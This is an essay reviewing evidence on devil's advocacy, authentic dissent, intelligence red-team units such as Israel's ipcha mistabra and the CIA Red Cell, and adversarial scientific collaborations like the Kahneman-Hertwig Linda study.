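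### Better than no challenge

The early evidence comes from research on business strategy, which compared devil's advocacy with two other procedures. In dialectical inquiry, someone criticizes the group's plan and proposes a rival one. In the consensus approach, members talk until they agree. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the quality of each group's recommendations and assumptions with the average for its individual members. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not.

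Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed fast-advancing middle managers as they used the same three procedures over time. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, report that the two conflict techniques, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy, became more effective with experience. They think this is because people at first find it odd, and even irritating, to argue for something they don't believe.

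Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). However, this research usually compared devil's advocacy with a weak alternative. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes that alternative as an expert-based approach in which decision makers get advice that nobody disputes.

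Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The devil's-advocate groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical-inquiry groups but took longer to write their plans. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers played a management game, and dialectical inquiry led to better long-term positioning than either devil's advocacy or consensus. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies since 1969 and found that the experiments favored devil's advocacy while case and field studies supported dialectical inquiry. The experiments mostly used students and the field studies used practicing managers,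 so the difference in results could be due to the participants as much as the techniques.

All this suggests that some challenge is better than none, but it doesn't establish that the disagreement itself helped. These techniques also impose an order on the discussion, and Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that the order alone could explain the improvement. Greitemeyer and colleagues also note that every member received the same information in the usual tasks. An advocate may therefore only have helped each person think harder about a file they had all read, as written criticism does for someone deciding alone. Such tasks don't test whether an advocate gets a group to share what only one member knows.

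### Real dissenters and people playing the part

The best-known evidence against appointing a devil's advocate comes from two experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, published in 2001. In the earlier one, people who heard a devil's advocate mostly thought of more support for their original view, whereas people who heard a real dissenter considered both sides. If that is right, a devil's advocate can entrench a group's view while making the group think it has tested that view.

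In that experiment, nobody knew what the advocate really thought. The follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), therefore used three kinds of advocate: one whom listeners knew to agree with the assigned position, one whom they knew to disagree with it, and one whose opinion they didn't know. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter did better on this measure than all three advocates.

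A group whose arguments are one-sided needs, roughly, more and better ideas. But the experiments measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so they don't show whether hearing a real dissenter makes a group more likely to reach the right decision.

Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) did measure decisions in *Uncovering hidden profiles*. Groups were given a mystery designed as a hidden profile, in which each member had a different clue. Groups in which one member played devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the mystery freely.

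The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Waddell and colleagues compared an advocate with no advocate, while Nemeth's follow-up compared an advocate with a real dissenter, and an appointed advocate could easily be better than none but worse than a real dissenter. The advocates also had different jobs. As Roberto (2012) describes it, the advocate in the mystery experiment had to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage people to think differently. Asking "how do we know that?" may draw out a fact that a colleague has kept to himself, even if nobody believes the questioner has a rival theory, whereas defending an assigned position mainly gives the others something to rebut.

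In the mystery experiment, Waddell and colleagues found more personal friction in the groups with a devil's advocate, and warned that this friction could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism, and expect it to help less when the shared facts point more strongly to the wrong answer.

People may resent objections less when they come from a machine than from a person. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied 48 people in groups of three senior members and one junior member, with and without a language model that supplied counterarguments. The model's objections made the atmosphere more flexible and left participants more satisfied with the process and the outcome. But satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because a group can be pleased with a wrong decision.

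### What groups choose to read

An advocate might also help earlier, when the group decides what information to look for. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined whether groups would look only for information that supported their choice. The participants were 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members favored the same option, and in others they were split. Some groups also used a devil's advocate.

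In the kind of experiment described in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008), a group makes a preliminary decision, such as which of two countries to invest in. It then receives a list of further material, such as expert evaluations, with a sentence on each item that reveals which side it supports, and picks what it wants to read. When all the members agreed, groups strongly preferred material on their own side. In an earlier experiment, from 2000, groups whose members agreed made more one-sided choices than the members' separate requests would have predicted, while groups whose members disagreed made less one-sided choices than predicted.

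Kerschreiter and colleagues then tested whether groups would read opposing arguments if they expected to need them. They used only groups whose members agreed, and offered each group ten articles, five for its position and five against. Half of the groups expected to write an essay justifying their decision, and the other half expected a written debate where they would have to refute counterarguments.

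The 41 groups of students, who discussed whether to shorten the time spent in college by a year, adjusted their reading to the task. Those preparing an essay asked for about 1.5 more supporting than opposing articles, while those preparing for a debate asked for slightly more opposing ones. The 44 groups of trainee naval sergeants, who discussed whether Germany should have a professional army, chose an average of 2.3 supporting articles and 0.9 opposing ones, with no significant difference between the two tasks. In a further experiment, confidence explained the difference between the students and the sergeants. Moderately confident groups read opposing articles when they expected to have to answer the other side, but highly confident groups did not.

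This casts doubt on the hope that expecting to face a devil's advocate will make a group prepare. It may work on groups that are somewhat unsure, but the groups that most need a challenge often feel no need to prepare for one. The experiment ended once the groups had made their choices, so it didn't test whether reading the opposing articles would have changed any minds.

### When nobody starts with the right answer

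If real disagreement helps, it may simply be because a divided group is more likely to include someone who is right. To test whether disagreement itself helps, researchers need groups whose members disagree but are all wrong.

Stasser and Titus tested whether disagreement helps in their 1985 experiment on student elections. They gave some groups information meant to lead all four members toward the same wrong candidate, and gave others information meant to lead two members toward one wrong candidate and two toward another. Of the groups meant to disagree, 12% chose the best candidate, against 24% of the groups meant to agree. But students did not always form the intended preferences, and a later analysis found that at most about a quarter of the groups had the intended mix of opinions.

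Schulz-Hardt and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their preferences before forming the groups. Students in Munich acted as a committee choosing a long-haul pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and the others each had four good and six bad. Each student saw only some of these points, which made the best candidate look worse than the other three. The researchers told the groups that their members had different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The groups had to decide unanimously, and a correct choice entered the members in a raffle for music vouchers. The results cover 135 groups of three.

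| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and none preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement therefore seems to help even when everyone is wrong. Whether one person dissented from the other two or all three disagreed made no difference to the success rate. The divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for the uniform groups, and mentioned 71% of the available facts instead of 54%. They were also less inclined to keep repeating points in favor of what they already preferred. The members of one uniform group exchanged no facts. They stated their preferences, saw that they all favored the same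 candidate, and chose that one.

The evidence that disagreement helps when everyone in the group is wrong is fragile, however. The difference between 7% and 26% just passes the usual test of statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.044. If one more of the uniform groups had chosen correctly, the p-value would have been about 0.11. Disagreement helped these groups overcome misleading information, but their 26% success rate was barely better than the 25% expected from picking one of the four candidates at random.

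The larger gain came from having one member who already favored the best candidate. That member had no special information and could not have proved the case alone. But someone who wants a candidate to win keeps bringing the discussion back to that candidate, which prompts the others to share facts they would otherwise have withheld. Groups with such a member mentioned 77% of the facts about the best candidate, compared with 58% in divided groups without one and 46% in uniform groups. The researchers could not assign that preference at random, so part of the gap may come from the kind of person who picks the best candidate on unfavorable evidence.

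This suggests that when a group's arguments mostly favor one side, it matters a lot which view the dissenter holds. An organizer who doesn't know the right answer can't deliberately choose a dissenter who has it, but bringing in people with several different views raises the chance that one of them is right.

### Combining assigned roles with real disagreement

Assigning someone to argue for each option, whatever the group's members believe, would be simpler. Greitemeyer and colleagues tried this with hidden profiles. In groups of three, each member argued for one of three options by mentioning its strengths or the others' weaknesses. Members swapped roles during the discussion so that everyone argued for every option and nobody had to withhold a fact because it hurt the option they were defending. The groups did this on four tasks in a row.

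Groups using the procedure mentioned more facts than groups in free discussion, both facts that everyone knew and facts that only one member knew. With practice, they mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew, while the free-discussion groups did not. Yet their decisions did not improve significantly with practice. It was apparently easier to get people to raise arguments than to get them to change their choice because of those arguments.

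Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, tested whether real disagreement and a devil's advocate reduce the tendency to keep putting resources into a losing course of action. They asked people individually how they would divide money between two alternatives, then formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind were given a devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and an advocate.

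The formal role may have given a real minority permission to speak, or made the others listen to it for longer. If so, an advocate is more useful for amplifying doubts that already exist in the group than for creating new ones. The experiment does not settle this, because it recorded what groups did with their money but not why. Some projects that have lost money deserve more of it, so groups can also escalate too little.

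### Why an assigned role might fall short

Listeners may discount an advocate partly because they think the person doesn't mean it. Nemeth holds a version of this view, and told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that the power of dissent comes from the other person's belief, not from the information they give. Doubts about sincerity don't seem to be the whole explanation, because in Nemeth's own follow-up experiment an advocate known to agree with the assigned position still did worse than the real dissenter. Perhaps people treat objections from someone appointed to object as a formality.

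The advocate may also argue less well. Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract, observes that an advocate loses nothing by letting the majority win and so has little reason to press hard. If so, effort could make up for a lack of belief. Nemeth gave Schlitz the example of Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that, before buying a stock it has settled on, requires a memo explaining why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and the writer must then answer questions about it. Nemeth called this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter. Nobody has compared the firm's decisions with and without the memos, but the anecdote suggests that a ten-minute performance is a poor test of what an assigned critic can do.

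Another possibility is that a weak challenge gives the majority practice in defending its view. People who answer an easy objection restate their own reasons, and Brauer and colleagues found that people became more extreme the more often they stated their view. That would explain the bolstering in Nemeth's earlier experiment. Unlike discounting, this explanation predicts that a sincere dissenter with bad arguments would entrench a group about as much as an advocate with bad arguments, and that an advocate with strong arguments would do little harm. An experiment could test this by giving the same strong and weak scripts to speakers the group believes are sincere and to speakers it knows are acting.

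Schulz-Hardt and colleagues emphasize another explanation, that real disagreement changes which facts people share. In their data, groups that talked more about the best candidate were more likely to choose that candidate, and once the researchers accounted for this, disagreement had no significant effect of its own. This fits the explanation but can't prove it, since a group that is starting to favor a candidate will also talk about that candidate more. Longer discussion can't fully explain the benefit of disagreement either, because other experiments have made groups discuss more without improving their decisions.

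If real dissenters have an advantage over appointed advocates because they share facts that others lack, they should lose much of it when everyone has read the same file. They should keep it if it comes from believing what they argue. A committee whose members all know the same things would gain little from a procedure for sharing facts, and would do better to look for someone who disagrees or to pay for new research.

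### Short tasks with known answers

The researchers build the task in these experiments around an answer they can check. In the pilot experiment, they selected 40 statements that students had rated as similar in importance, divided them up, and told the groups that a best candidate existed. Together, the members of each group had all the evidence they needed to find that candidate. In most real disputes, nobody knows whether there is a missing argument, people disagree about how much each fact should count, and the facts that would settle the matter may not be known for years. The hidden-profile experiments are therefore good evidence about how to get people to share what they know, but weak evidence about how to find arguments nobody has thought of. Nemeth's experiments come closer to the second problem, but they don't measure whether the new ideas were true.

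The participants also had little at stake. A session of the pilot experiment lasted about 100 minutes, and the students received nine euros. Their careers did not depend on which candidate they supported, and they did not have to work together afterward.

Studies of real companies are less encouraging about dissent. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles, concluded that disagreement among top managers over fundamental questions of strategy had negative effects on their organizations. According to Rice Business's summary, this is because managers who feel they have been in a fight stop listening to the other side and pass on less relevant information, the opposite of what happened among the students in Munich.

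Causation could partly run the other way, because managers of a company in trouble have more to disagree about. But the pattern fits what De Dreu and Weingart report from experiments, which is that disagreement before a discussion seems to improve decisions, but the benefit quickly disappears as conflict intensifies. Laboratory groups rarely reach that point, while colleagues who have argued publicly about the same question for years, with their reputations at stake, may have passed it before anyone appoints a devil's advocate.

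## Have standing red teams and devil's-advocate units changed official judgments?

For about fifty years, Israeli military intelligence has employed people to argue against its assessments, and US agencies have tried several versions of the idea. Unlike participants in laboratory experiments, these critics see secret information, deal with questions of war, and have to keep working with the colleagues they criticize.

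### A unit born of a surprise

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked an unprepared Israel. Israeli intelligence officers had seen the preparations for war but explained them away because they assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had enough air power, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this assumption the *conceptzia*, or "concept" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). After the war an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, recommended a unit to challenge such assumptions. Israelis call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, roughly Aramaic for "the opposite is more likely."

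The unit comments on the work of military intelligence's research division. It can also issue a formal paper arguing against the prevailing view, whether or not the unit's head believes the argument. Kuperwasser, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, says its memos go directly to the director of military intelligence and the main decision makers. This freedom is unusual, since in the fall of 2023 even the head of the research division needed permission to send the prime minister a letter of warning.

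### Lebanon and a missile

In Even, Kashi and Israel's chapter of the Hebrew book *The Devil's Advocate* (2023), three officers involved in the unit's work describe some of its cases and warn that their account gives only one side.

In the late 1990s Israeli troops occupied a strip of southern Lebanon, where the armed group Hezbollah was regularly killing them. Military intelligence expected that if Israel left without Syria's agreement, Hezbollah would extend its attacks into Israel. In March 1998 the review unit issued a formal paper predicting that attacks would fall significantly, at least for the first few years. The unit reasoned that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted a withdrawal for years and would not risk giving Israel a reason to come back. It issued a second paper in May 1999. The intelligence chiefs discussed both papers and rejected them.

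Ehud Barak became prime minister that summer, determined to leave Lebanon within a year. His office welcomed the unit's papers and used them in its discussions. Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border did decline, although Hezbollah seized Israeli soldiers that October and again in 2006, and the second seizure started a war. A former head of the research division called the episode the unit's greatest success. The unit did get a missing and largely correct argument to the prime minister, but Barak already wanted to withdraw, and the analysts did not change their view.

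The second case began in April 2003, when Shlomo Kashi, then head of the unit, was teaching naval intelligence officers to reason from hypotheses. They asked him to demonstrate on the question of whether Hezbollah had anti-ship weapons. The official answer was no. Kashi asked whether Iran had anti-ship missiles, whether it would refuse to give them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. The students agreed that Iran had them and that neither refusal was plausible. This implied that Israel had either failed to collect the evidence or misread it. Kashi searched the files and found several reports that Hezbollah had shore-to-ship missiles. He wrote to naval intelligence the next day and got no reply.

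In July 2006 one of those missiles hit the Israeli warship Hanit and killed four crew members. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system, because naval intelligence had denied that Hezbollah had such weapons, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security*. Officers later discovered that naval intelligence had drafted an answer to Kashi in 2003 but never sent it. In the draft, naval intelligence acknowledged the reports but argued that Iran would not give such an advanced missile to a terrorist group.

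The right to write to anyone is of limited use if nobody has to reply. Kashi had the right answer three years early, but he did not press naval intelligence after the first letter. He filed the question under unsolved problems and checked each month for new information, which never came.

The same chapter covers Israel's discovery of a secret nuclear reactor in Syria, to which the review unit contributed little. Researchers in the nuclear branch developed the theory that the reactor existed themselves and kept arguing for it against colleagues who belittled it. This fits the laboratory finding that people who believe the dissenting view they argue do better than people assigned to argue one, though one episode can't establish that.

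### Four warnings in September 2023

By 2023 Israeli leaders had a similar concept about Hamas, which governed Gaza. They believed it could not mount a large ground attack and would not want to, because calm on the border brought Gaza jobs and investment. On October 7 Hamas fighters broke into southern Israel, killed more than a thousand people and took more than 200 hostages.

The head of the review unit had challenged this belief four times in the preceding weeks, according to a letter he wrote that December, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent notes to all the senior decision makers in the army and the government on September 21 and 26, and repeated the argument at an annual strategy session on September 26 and at a debate before the head of military intelligence the next day. He thought Hamas would soon start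 a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving toward normal relations and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering. Hanauer and Connell found no sign that anyone heeded his warnings.

After the attack, everyone in Israeli intelligence had a motive to remember having doubts, but the notes would be hard to invent because so many people had received them. Still, the warnings predicted less than what happened. "Confrontation" could mean rocket fire, and one television headline quotes the unit's head as saying he had imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts." A reader who believed him might have reinforced the border without preparing for an invasion.

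Other people in military intelligence had better evidence of an invasion. Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas attack plan, Jericho Wall, and a sergeant in the unit that intercepts communications reported that Hamas was rehearsing it. Soldiers watching the border saw people with maps examining the fence, once or twice a week at first and almost constantly by the end. The sergeant and the border observers could not get their warnings past their own superiors, while the head of the review unit had access to senior leaders but argued mainly from diplomacy. Hanauer and Connell blame this partly on the lack of any formal process for bringing dissenters into the analysis.

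By then the review unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. Hanauer and Connell think this was far too few people, but they doubt that a larger staff would have convinced leaders who were "unwilling to be persuaded." They found no senior leader who asked for a skeptical look at the Gaza intelligence until the army's chief of staff did so in the early hours of October 7.

An open-minded reader still has some reason to discount a standing critic. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 5%. Because its job is to dissent, the unit might send a warning 90% of the time when an attack was coming and 70% of the time when it wasn't. Its warning should then raise the leaders' estimate only to about 6%. If the unit would send one 50% of the time before an attack but only 5% of the time otherwise, a warning should raise the estimate to about 34%. To judge how much weight the September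 notes deserved, one would have to know how often the unit had sent similar notes in quiet months. Even and colleagues think the Lebanon papers carried more weight because the unit seldom issued formal opposing papers.

*Intelligence Supervision*, Kobi Michael's review of their book for INSS, reports their finding that the unit's effectiveness depends heavily on how much the director of military intelligence trusts its head. If so, the unit is weakest under a director firmly attached to the prevailing view, which is when Israel most needs it.

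The army published its own review of the failure in February 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning To Israel* (2025), but argument about responsibility continues. In September 2026 the army dismissed the Gaza Division's intelligence officer, who had allegedly called the warnings "completely imaginary," as Swan (2026) reports in *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*. The officer argues in court files that the army is punishing him for broader failures, according to Ganot's *'Targeted killing'* (2026). Hanauer and Connell's account gives that argument some support, since it traces the mistaken belief up through the army command to the prime minister. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), Roni Numa, a reserve general who investigated the failure, blames reliance on technology. Milshtein (2026),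 in *50 years and one day*, sees a repeat of the groupthink of 1973, though Israel had studied that war for decades.

### The American version, and Iraq

The 1973 war also surprised US analysts, and William Colby wanted their work to include an automatic challenge to the consensus. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, reports that in January 1974 General Daniel Graham, later a member of Team B, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. He suggested attaching an artificial dissent, labeled as such, to estimates that the agencies had passed unanimously year after year.

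Graham's colleagues then interviewed senior intelligence managers, most of whom disliked the idea. Some thought a role-player would take increasingly extreme positions because everyone knew he was acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a dissent that the agencies had no reason to think correct. Most preferred that colleagues question one another while drafting, though a few saw a use for a formal challenge where a mistake by the majority would have very serious consequences. According to the resulting study, managers were most willing to accept the kinds of challenge least likely to have any real effect, and the agencies created no unit.

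Just after the attacks of September 11, 2001, CIA director George Tenet set up a standing red team called the Red Cell. Its small staff wrote short, deliberately speculative papers for senior officials, at first mostly about terrorism. Few of those papers are public, but WikiLeaks released two from 2010. One considered what would follow if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. The other suggested ways to keep European voters behind the war in Afghanistan, so it helped officials carry out a policy rather than challenging a judgment.

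The Red Cell was about a year old in October 2002, when the US agencies judged, in an estimate written in less than three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear program. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think." It found that analysts and managers presumed so strongly that Iraq had these weapons that they did not use the formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons.

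The Iraq estimate is poor evidence about whether red teams can persuade anyone, because nobody assigned one to challenge the central assumption. It does show that an agency can have procedures or units for dissent and not use them on the most important question.

Some government experts also genuinely disagreed. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and experts at the Energy Department thought that the aluminum tubes Iraq was buying, a main piece of evidence, were probably not meant for enriching uranium. Both objections were right and appeared in the estimate, but the majority did not change its judgment. No agency dissented from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

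The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the assessments of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction rested on how plausible it seemed that Saddam Hussein would want them. If he was right, challenging individual reports would have helped only modestly. Analysts lacked a convincing explanation for why a leader without these weapons would act as though he had something to hide.

### Was bin Laden in Abbottabad?

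In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The evidence was circumstantial, and the compound might have belonged to another terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the probabilities that President Obama's advisers gave him, relying mainly on journalists' accounts of a meeting in March.

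| Source of the estimate | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| Leader of the CIA team searching for him | As high as 95% |
| Most of the people present | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, a senior CIA official | 60% |
| A red team charged with questioning the evidence | 30% or 40% |
| Obama's own conclusion | About 50% |

Obama complained that the discussion had given him "not more certainty but more confusion." A week after the raid, he told a television interviewer that it had been "a 55-45 situation," according to WUSF (2014).

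Friedman and Zeckhauser think the president gave the low numbers too much weight. If estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95% are equally believable, a decision maker should act on their average, 69%. They would give the red team's 40% less weight than the others because its members had instructions to be skeptical, so their figure was not an unbiased estimate. Leaving it out raises the average to 78%. They accept that a red team can be right and can help others refine their estimates. On this reasoning, the other reviewers should answer the red team's objections and revise their own numbers, and the president should then ignore the red team's number.

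Obama also called the decision "a flip of the coin." Kay, however, in *The Point Of Probabilities*, thinks Obama was recognizing that he had to decide without knowing, not stating a probability. If so, he did not miscalculate. Either way, he ordered the raid despite the red team's low figure.

Bin Laden was there, so the team leader's estimate was the closest and the red team's was the furthest off. But one outcome is weak evidence of which estimate was most reasonable, because events with a 40% chance happen two times in five.

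Morell's 60% may be the more instructive number. Taking part in the debate over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of drawing firm conclusions from partial evidence. He and his colleagues were all looking at the same intelligence, and he thought their estimates differed because of their past experience. The president could take Morell's figure at face value because it reflected his own doubt, but could not do the same with the red team's.

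### Procedures instead of people

An agency can also try to get all its analysts to criticize their own work. Since the Iraq failure, US rules have required analysts to consider plausible alternatives, and agencies teach structured techniques for this. Hanauer and Connell say a RAND study found that intelligence reports using these techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes than other reports. They think such training would have helped the Israelis. Covering more outcomes brings in more arguments, but it doesn't show that the conclusions were more accurate.

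The best-known technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed to counter people's tendency to look for support for what they already believe. The analyst lists all the reasonable explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst removes evidence that fits every explanation, because it can't distinguish between them, and then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

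Experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem for which the correct probabilities could be calculated. Half had just learned the technique and used it, and the others worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some steps, and found mixed evidence that the technique reduced bias. Martha Whitesmith's tests of the version taught to British analysts found no significant effect on confirmation bias.

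Simple arithmetic did much better. Mandel and his colleagues cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts. Like the hidden-profile experiments, this one supplied all the evidence, so it can't show whether the technique helps analysts think of a missing explanation, which was the problem in 1973 and 2002. But for an agency that wants more accurate numbers, the evidence favors averaging independent estimates over filling in the table.

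### Secret successes and forgotten false alarms

*Devil's advocacy and cyber security* concludes that the Israeli unit has partly contained groupthink. The public cases can't establish this because they are a skewed sample. Reporters and investigators find and report a critic's memo when leaders ignored it and disaster followed. When a critic persuades analysts before they publish, outsiders see only a sound assessment, which makes these units look less influential than they are. When a critic is wrong, hardly anyone has a reason to write about it, so the units' judgment looks better than it is. Kashi's letter about the missile would be much less impressive if the unit had sent five hundred such letters than if it had sent ten.

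Even and colleagues object to judging the unit by how often it is right. They point out that if it were more accurate than the research division, the army should replace the division with it. They see its job as warning of rare, serious failures and making analysts more careful, and they think a few successes justify its tiny cost. This is reasonable if we count only salaries, but it leaves out the harm from acting on false alarms, which can include calling up reservists or moving troops away from a real threat.

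An agency should also be able to measure whether critics' memos affect analysts' thinking. Analysts who take objections seriously will sometimes change their probability estimates, so the agency could record those estimates before and after each memo, along with the critic's estimate and the eventual outcome. It could then learn whether its critics were improving its judgments, even if it kept the results secret.

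## What happens when rival scientists design a study together?

In an adversarial collaboration, critics help design the study, whereas a critic inside an intelligence agency usually comments on work that someone else has already done. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who coined the term, disliked the usual exchange of critiques, replies and rejoinders in journals. *Teams of Rivals*, in American Scientist, quotes him describing it as one "in which hardly anyone ever admits an error." In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traced his first attempt to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about experiments they had run together about forty years earlier.

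### The protocol

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tried the method on a dispute of their own, then published a protocol for it in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). The protocol works roughly as follows.

1. The rivals agree on a question. If they are far apart, they ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, who coordinates the work, settles disagreements and collects the data.
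2. They design a first study that both accept as an informative test. Each says in advance what results would change his or her mind, at least to some extent, and how he or she would interpret an unwelcome result. The arbiter records this, so that nobody can later argue about who predicted what.
3. If they disagree about unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
4. They accept beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
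5. They commit to publishing together, whatever the result. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that everyone accepts. If the rivals still disagree, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter limits its length.
6. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one of the rivals if the other stops cooperating. The article must then say so.

The protocol also calls for strict deadlines, because "delay is likely to breed discord," and gives the arbiter the casting vote on where to publish. The second step matters most for correcting a one-sided view, because it is much harder to explain away a result after writing down that it would count against you. Mellers and her co-authors admitted some "mishaps" in their own project and offered the list as advice that would have made it go better.

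### Linda, the bank teller

Their dispute was about Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy, worried about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype.

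Ralph Hertwig blamed the wording for the error, at least when researchers asked how many women like Linda fit each description. "Bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" does, and on that reading a higher number than for bank tellers alone is correct. He proposed a clumsier phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists," to rule that reading out. Hertwig predicted that the error would then disappear, and Kahneman predicted that it would not.

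Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. Separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fit one description, and in two of the experiments they also judged other categories, such as high school teachers. The students made the error if the average estimate for a combined description was significantly higher than the average for bank tellers.

| Experiment | Other categories judged | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
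|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, designed jointly | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2, Hertwig's proposal | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| 3, Kahneman's proposal | Five, which students also ranked | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first experiment. Both men had expected another phrase, "bank tellers who are feminists," to remove the error, but the error remained, with an average of 34.6. In the second experiment, Hertwig removed the extra category, and the error disappeared with his phrase. In the third, Kahneman added more categories, and the error returned. Each man's follow-up experiment therefore supported his own side, and a reader who saw only one of them would have reached the wrong conclusion. The error depended on whether people were comparing several categories, which none of the three researchers had anticipated.

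In his closing statement, Kahneman wrote that two of the experiments had "conclusively rejected" Hertwig's explanation, but that the other "came as a complete surprise to me." He offered an explanation, admitted he had thought of it afterward, and suggested ways to test it. Hertwig accepted that ambiguous wording had mattered less in those two experiments but thought it was too early to rule it out. They still disagreed, though about a narrower question. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists one later attempt, by Chandrashekar and colleagues in 2021, who found the error with Linda and no support for Hertwig's explanation, but did not find the error with a second character, James.

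### Finding out why two results conflict

Mellers and her co-authors presented their method as new. A few months later, they published an *Erratum* (2001) reporting that Edwin Locke had told them the method, "though good, is not new." Locke had mediated a similar project by Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, which the three published in 1988.

Latham's experiments suggested that people work about as well toward a goal someone assigns them as toward one they helped set. Erez's suggested that taking part in setting the goal matters a lot. In a retrospective for SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, Christopher Castille describes how the two tried to find out why their results differed. Each reviewed the other's studies, and then, with Locke present, they listed every difference that was a possible cause. Erez had used group discussions in Israel, while Latham had usually paired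 one person with a supervisor or experimenter in North America. The tasks they gave their subjects differed in importance, and half of Erez's subjects had set their own goals before getting new ones.

Latham and Erez had also given different instructions, which their published articles did not fully describe. Latham thanked people for coming, explained who wanted the work done, and called the goal difficult but attainable. Erez told people what score to reach and how many minutes they had.

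Latham and Erez ran four experiments, each directing two, and found that differences in their instructions were the main reason their earlier results had conflicted. Both accepted that an assigned goal works as well as a jointly set one if someone explains and encourages it. Group discussion and cultural values made little or no difference. Each of the three wrote a closing commentary, and some disagreements remained. As in the hidden-profile experiments, each rival knew something about their own procedure that the other needed to solve the problem. They had good reason to share it, since neither could explain the other's results without it.

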